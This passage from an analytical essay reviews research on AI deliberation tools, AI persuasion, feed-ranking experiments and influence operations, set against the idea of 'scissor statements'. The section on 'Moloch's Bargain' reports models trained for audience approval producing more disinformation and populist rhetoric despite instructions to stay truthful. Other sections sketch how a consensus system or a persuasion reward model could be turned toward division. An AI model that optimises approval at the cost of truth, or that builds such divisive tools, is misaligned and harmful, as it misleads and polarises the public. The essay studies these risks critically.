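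Finally, the researcher could measure hostility after discussion. This would mean randomly assigning people to small groups that discuss the candidate statement, a familiar wedge issue such as abortion, or a dull statement, and asking everyone before and after how much they like and trust the people who disagree with them. If the candidate caused no more hostility than abortion did, the program would have found only another wedge issue. If people disliked each other just as much after discussing the dull statement, the cause would be the conversation itself.

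Opinion and hostility should be measured separately because they can change independently. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomized trial in which one person in a divisive online conversation received suggested messages from an AI assistant. The partners of people who got this help reported better conversations, and both sides became more willing to let opponents express and argue for their views, but nobody's policy positions changed. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) describes a case in which positions move apart while affective polarization, people's dislike and distrust of the other political side, eases. Measuring only positions would have missed the improvement in both cases.

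### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that searches for sentences people can agree on. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would agree.

Each member of a small group, typically five people, writes a short private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second uses each member's opinion to predict how that member would rank the drafts, and the program combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election. The members then rank the leading drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner, and the program uses these criticisms to prepare a revised set.

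*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a follow-up essay, describes the design in more detail. The simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity, and a designer can change how it counts votes, for instance to give a minority more weight. In principle, a designer could also make it choose the draft on which the predicted rankings split most evenly. The result would be closer to Shiri's Scissor than anything ChatGPT wrote for LessWrong, because it would start from the opinions of the people it was meant to divide. It would still predict only which statements people endorse, not whether they would stop speaking to each other over them.

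Tessler and colleagues first compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups. The human mediators were ordinary participants who had some training and were promised a bonus if the group preferred their statement. Members preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference between the machine's and the humans' statements in whether they summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

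The researchers also measured division directly by subtracting the percentage of a group on one side of a question from the percentage on the other, so that an even split scores 0 and unanimity scores 100. Across three sets of groups, this score rose by about eight points on average, equivalent to moving from a 60–40 split to 64–36. In the first set, the share of unanimous groups grew from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Groups that only read and rated each other's opinions didn't converge, so exposure to the other side can't explain the result. AI may not be essential either, since an exploratory analysis found that opinions converged about as much when the group had preferred the human mediator's statement. This suggests that private mediation itself accounts for much of the convergence.

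The machine's statements reflected minority views as well as majority ones. Minorities made up 29 per cent of the divided groups on average, and their views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 after the round of criticism.

Most participants came from a crowdsourcing site, but Tessler and colleagues also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Over three weekly sessions, the groups discussed the same nine questions, and their opinions tended to shift in the same direction on five of them. Support for reducing the prison population, for example, rose from 60 to 75 per cent. Opinion on Brexit didn't move. Brexit is only one question, but it had probably turned British people against each other more than any of the other eight, so it is the closest the experiment came to testing a scissor.

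The researchers also kept people away from the conditions that make a scissor dangerous. They vetted the questions to avoid provoking offensive comments, and group members wrote to the machine in private and never argued with each other. The main results concern endorsement and opinion, so they don't show whether members came to like their opponents more. The machine also doesn't check facts, so a group with ill-informed opinions may get an ill-informed statement.

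*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas himself never thought discussion should be organized to produce agreement. Tessler and colleagues partly anticipated this objection, pointing out that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly, without having come to share one view. This is a good answer for the statements, but it doesn't cover the shifts in opinion, which the researchers also present as a success.

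Getting people to take part is another difficulty. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation run by AI, especially if they were already sceptical of the technology, although the study didn't test the output of an actual system. Even if the AI drafts quickly, those who join must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies this demand on attention as the main obstacle to large deliberations and proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf.

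## AI persuasion and the ranking of social media feeds

### Models trained to persuade

The Habermas Machine shifted opinions while looking for common ground. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested what makes language models more persuasive when they are told to change opinions. Across three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100, talked for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

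According to Hackenburg and colleagues, a 200-word text by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it 2.9 points more than the text did. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the conversation's effect remained.

Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing used to train them. Post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different post-training, differed by 3.5 points. Personalizing the arguments, by giving the model details of the participant's views and background, added less than half a point. Telling the model to use plenty of facts and evidence worked best, producing a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple request to be as persuasive as possible. Some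 techniques from the psychology of persuasion, such as reframing an issue in terms of the listener's own moral values, did worse than the simple request.

Anyone trying to build Shiri's program would be most interested in the reward model, which scores another model's writing. Hackenburg and colleagues trained theirs on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would change the listener's belief. The persuading model then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. In open models, this added 2.3 points to a baseline effect of 7.3, and it made a small model at least as persuasive as the older and much larger version of GPT-4o. An engineer could train a reward model to predict something else, such as anger at the other side, but would first need many conversations with measurements of that anger.

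The gains in persuasion came with a loss of accuracy. Fact-checking software, which the researchers tested against professional fact-checkers, rated 81 per cent of the models' claims as accurate overall. Only 62 per cent of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it had instructions to use facts and evidence, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7 per cent, or between six and seven, would be inaccurate, compared with about one in the average condition. The inaccurate claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, though. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims and was no more persuasive.

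None of this amounts to a scissor statement. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that their most persuasive combination would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. If those people made up half the audience, the other half would move by only 5.3 points, and the gap between the two halves would shrink by about 21 points. To widen the gap, someone would have to give each side its own persuader. If each half heard only the case for what it already believed, and moved by the same 5.3 points, the gap would grow by nearly 11 points. The experiments didn't test that arrangement, and they measured opinions about policy, not whether people came to dislike each other.

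The experiments therefore concern the power to change minds, which matters little in the story because its characters are certain from the start. To persuade people, the models needed pages of argument and paid participants, much more than a scissor statement requires. Hackenburg and colleagues doubted that many people would sit through such conversations outside a survey.

Newer evidence makes that doubt less reassuring. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI with ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI was more persuasive than the humans. According to the paper, hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, so at least some people have these conversations without being paid.

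### Models trained to win an audience

A program can also learn from what an audience likes, whether or not anybody changes their mind. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models this way to sell products, campaign for election and post about the news. The title alludes to "Meditations on Moloch", Alexander's 2014 essay on the destructive effects of competition. El and Zou cite that essay but not "Sort By Controversial".

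El and Zou used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. For the election task, a model wrote two campaign messages based on a real candidate's biography. Another model, GPT-4o mini, then simulated 20 voters with different personalities, each of whom commented on the messages and chose one. El and Zou trained the campaigning model on whichever message the majority preferred. In a second version, which they called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the voters' comments.

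The trained models then competed against their untrained versions, so a model that had learned nothing would win half the time. A third model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for disinformation. The results for text feedback were:

| Model and task | Wins against untrained version | Disinformation before training | Disinformation after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
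| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou's best-known figure, a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation on social media, comes from the third row. The starting level was very low, and Llama's disinformation fell on the same task even as its posts became more popular. El and Zou's summary of the election task also combines results from different models. It pairs Llama's 4.9 per cent gain in vote share with Qwen's increases under the simpler training method, which were 22.3 per cent in disinformation and 12.5 per cent in populist rhetoric. Qwen's vote share rose by only 2.4 points under that method.

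Disinformation and populism rose in both models on the election task, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. The share of populist messages rose from 26.7 to 29.9 per cent in Qwen and from 23.0 to 25.0 per cent in Llama. In one example, an untrained model called a candidate a "powerful defender of our Constitution". After training, the model described the candidate as opposing "the radical progressive left's assault" on it, though nobody had asked for an opponent.

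This connects the study only loosely to the part of the story about rewarding division. El and Zou rewarded majority approval, so a message that won by 11 votes to 9 counted the same as one that won by 20 to nothing. A program designed to find scissor statements would have to keep the individual votes and learn from the close results. The voters were also simulated. El and Zou tested Llama's sales pitches on real people, who chose the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons, but they didn't run a similar test for campaign messages or news posts. Real voters might reward an attack on the radical left more than GPT-4o mini did, or they might be tired of hearing it.

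### What Twitter's ranking promoted

Social media companies run a version of this contest with real people, in which users write the posts and a ranking algorithm promotes those it predicts will get engagement. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden found in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021) that posts about political opponents were much more likely to be shared, and that mentioning opponents predicted sharing better than emotional language did. This doesn't show that ranking is responsible, because people may choose to follow accounts that attack the other side.

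Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tried to separate the two. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that the site's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants answered questions about all of these tweets in random order, without knowing which set each tweet came from.

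The algorithm's selection contained more hostility to political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations. It was also more partisan and much angrier, and anger rose most among political tweets. After reading the selection, participants felt worse about the other side and slightly better about their own.

Overall, participants slightly preferred the algorithm's choices to the most recent tweets, but they liked its political choices less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Someone may well stop to read, or angrily answer, a tweet they would rather not have seen. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) likewise traces the mismatch between the feed and users' values to tensions in engagement.

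Milli and colleagues simulated one possible remedy by ranking about 20 tweets for each person according to whether that person said they wanted to see more like them. Hostility fell, but almost entirely because tweets attacking the reader's own side disappeared. Attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level. By the story's logic, this feed would be fairly safe because people would seldom encounter anyone who disagreed with them, but it would also leave them less prepared when they did.

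The audit supports the idea that ranking by engagement can reward division, at least on one platform at one time. It can't show how long the bad feeling lasted, because participants reported their feelings immediately after reading each tweet. They were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally. The audit didn't measure how ranking changes what people learn to write, which may be the largest effect of ranking.

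### Experiments on the feed

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that altered the feeds of 1,256 people on X, formerly Twitter, to test whether hostile posts change how people feel about their political opponents. The researchers did this without the company's help, using a browser extension that participants installed. The extension sent each batch of posts to a language model, which looked for eight kinds of content, including partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A political post counted as hostile if it showed at least four of the eight.

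The experiment ran during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Participants' feeds were unchanged for the first three days. For the next week, the extension either moved hostile posts far down the feed or added more of them, while control groups kept their usual feeds. Participants then rated the other party's supporters on a thermometer from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts gave ratings 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more gave ratings 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to roughly three years of change in American affective polarization.

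One treatment cut exposure to hostile posts by 91 per cent and the other raised it by only 23 per cent, yet their effects were similar in size. A few extra attacks might do a lot of damage, but the estimates are too rough to tell. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warming and from 0.17 to 4.79 for the cooling. Anger and sadness changed while people were using the site but not in the survey afterwards. Beckwith notes in his summary of the study, *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes*, that nobody knows whether the warmer or colder feelings last.

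The experiment also casts some doubt on the claim that hostility increases engagement. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Removing the hostile posts had no significant effect on how long people stayed or how often they liked and reposted. If that holds up, X could show people fewer hostile posts without losing much business.

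For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, one of two larger studies published in 2026, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American users to keep to either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm on increased engagement and made opinions more conservative. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, 25 per cent of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who didn't. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, perhaps because people kept following the accounts it had led them to. Neither switch significantly changed affective polarization.

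This result is compatible with Piccardi's because the experiments changed different things. Piccardi and colleagues moved only the most hostile posts. Gauthier and colleagues compared two complete feeds, and a chronological feed also contains plenty of hostility if its owner follows angry people. So hostile posts can make people colder towards their opponents even though X's algorithm as a whole had no detectable effect of that kind.

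*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative ways of choosing posts on Facebook, Reddit and X. The 9,386 participants used the altered feeds for up to six months around the 2024 election. Taken together, the alternatives reduced affective polarization by about 0.03 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by 1.5 degrees. They had no detectable effect on empathy for the other side or on support for partisan violence. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit and slightly more on X, and they reported somewhat worse experiences on the platforms.

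One alternative replaced political posts with others that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable. This is similar to the peacemaking program that a MetaFilter reader wanted the story's narrator to build. On its own, it didn't significantly reduce polarization. The two alternatives that did were a ranking that promoted thoughtful posts and demoted toxic ones, and a feed with added articles from reliable news organizations. The news feed's designers had mainly hoped it would teach people about current events, but it apparently didn't.

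All these effects, such as feeling two degrees colder towards Republicans, are tiny compared with those in the story, where people can come to think of nuking the world to be rid of their opponents. The experiments could understate what a platform might do, since they reached people only on computers and didn't change anyone else's feed. Stray and colleagues expect a larger benefit if a whole platform changed its ranking, because people would then have a reason to write different posts. By the same reasoning, a platform that rewards hostility could do more harm than the experiments suggest.

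### Deliberate use

The story's narrator concludes that somebody is setting people against each other on purpose. Russian operatives had done this in Houston two years before Alexander published the story, using two Facebook pages they ran. The Texas Tribune (2017) reported that one page, Heart of Texas, had advertised a rally to "Stop Islamification of Texas" outside an Islamic centre at noon on 21 May 2016. The other, United Muslims of America, advertised a rally to "Save Islamic Knowledge" at the same place and time.

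Kruzel (2017) reported that the pages had more than 250,000 and more than 328,000 followers, and that nearly 15,000 people had seen the advertisements. Small numbers of protesters from both sides turned up, and Houston Press described one group of about ten people. Richard Burr, who chaired the US Senate's intelligence committee, said that neither side could have known that Russian trolls were encouraging both. According to Business Insider, he estimated that organizing and promoting the protests cost about $200.

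The operatives didn't need a scissor statement, because Americans were already arguing about Islam and immigration, which are ordinary wedge issues. But even a scissor statement needs people who disagree to meet, and the operatives used two advertisements and no AI to bring them to opposite sides of the same street.

OpenAI's reports on the misuse of its models give some idea of what AI has added since. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) covers ten cases, including covert influence attempts possibly linked to Russia and Iran. In October 2025, IT Brew (2025) reported that the company had seen no evidence of attackers using its models to produce new offensive capabilities, including malware. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes people who typically combine AI with older tools, such as websites and social media accounts, and who may use several companies'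 models for different parts of a job.

Much of that job is routine. The people behind some of the accounts in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins, and had it extract usernames and tidy data for spreadsheets. They also invented Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer to criticize the United States, a tactic OpenAI thought was new. In another case, ChatGPT refused to help a user with links to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). These people were trying to promote or discredit somebody, or to save themselves work, rather than searching for a sentence that would divide a population.

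Their measured reach was mostly small. OpenAI placed one group of accounts, which it called "Tech and Tariffs", in Category One of the Breakout Scale, which ranks how far influence operations spread. Category One is the lowest level, for activity that stays on one platform. Where posts did attract attention, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) attributes this mainly to factors other than AI-generated content, notably the popularity of the accounts that posted them. Even well-written false posts need an audience, and Heart of Texas had built one before it called people to protest in the street.

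OpenAI has an interest in how dangerous its products appear, and it can report only the operations it catches. Its measures of reach also suit public posts better than private conversations, which leave few likes or shares to count. According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, covert operations now reportedly use AI to exchange messages with individual members of the public. Hackenburg's experiments suggest that this should be more persuasive than posting.
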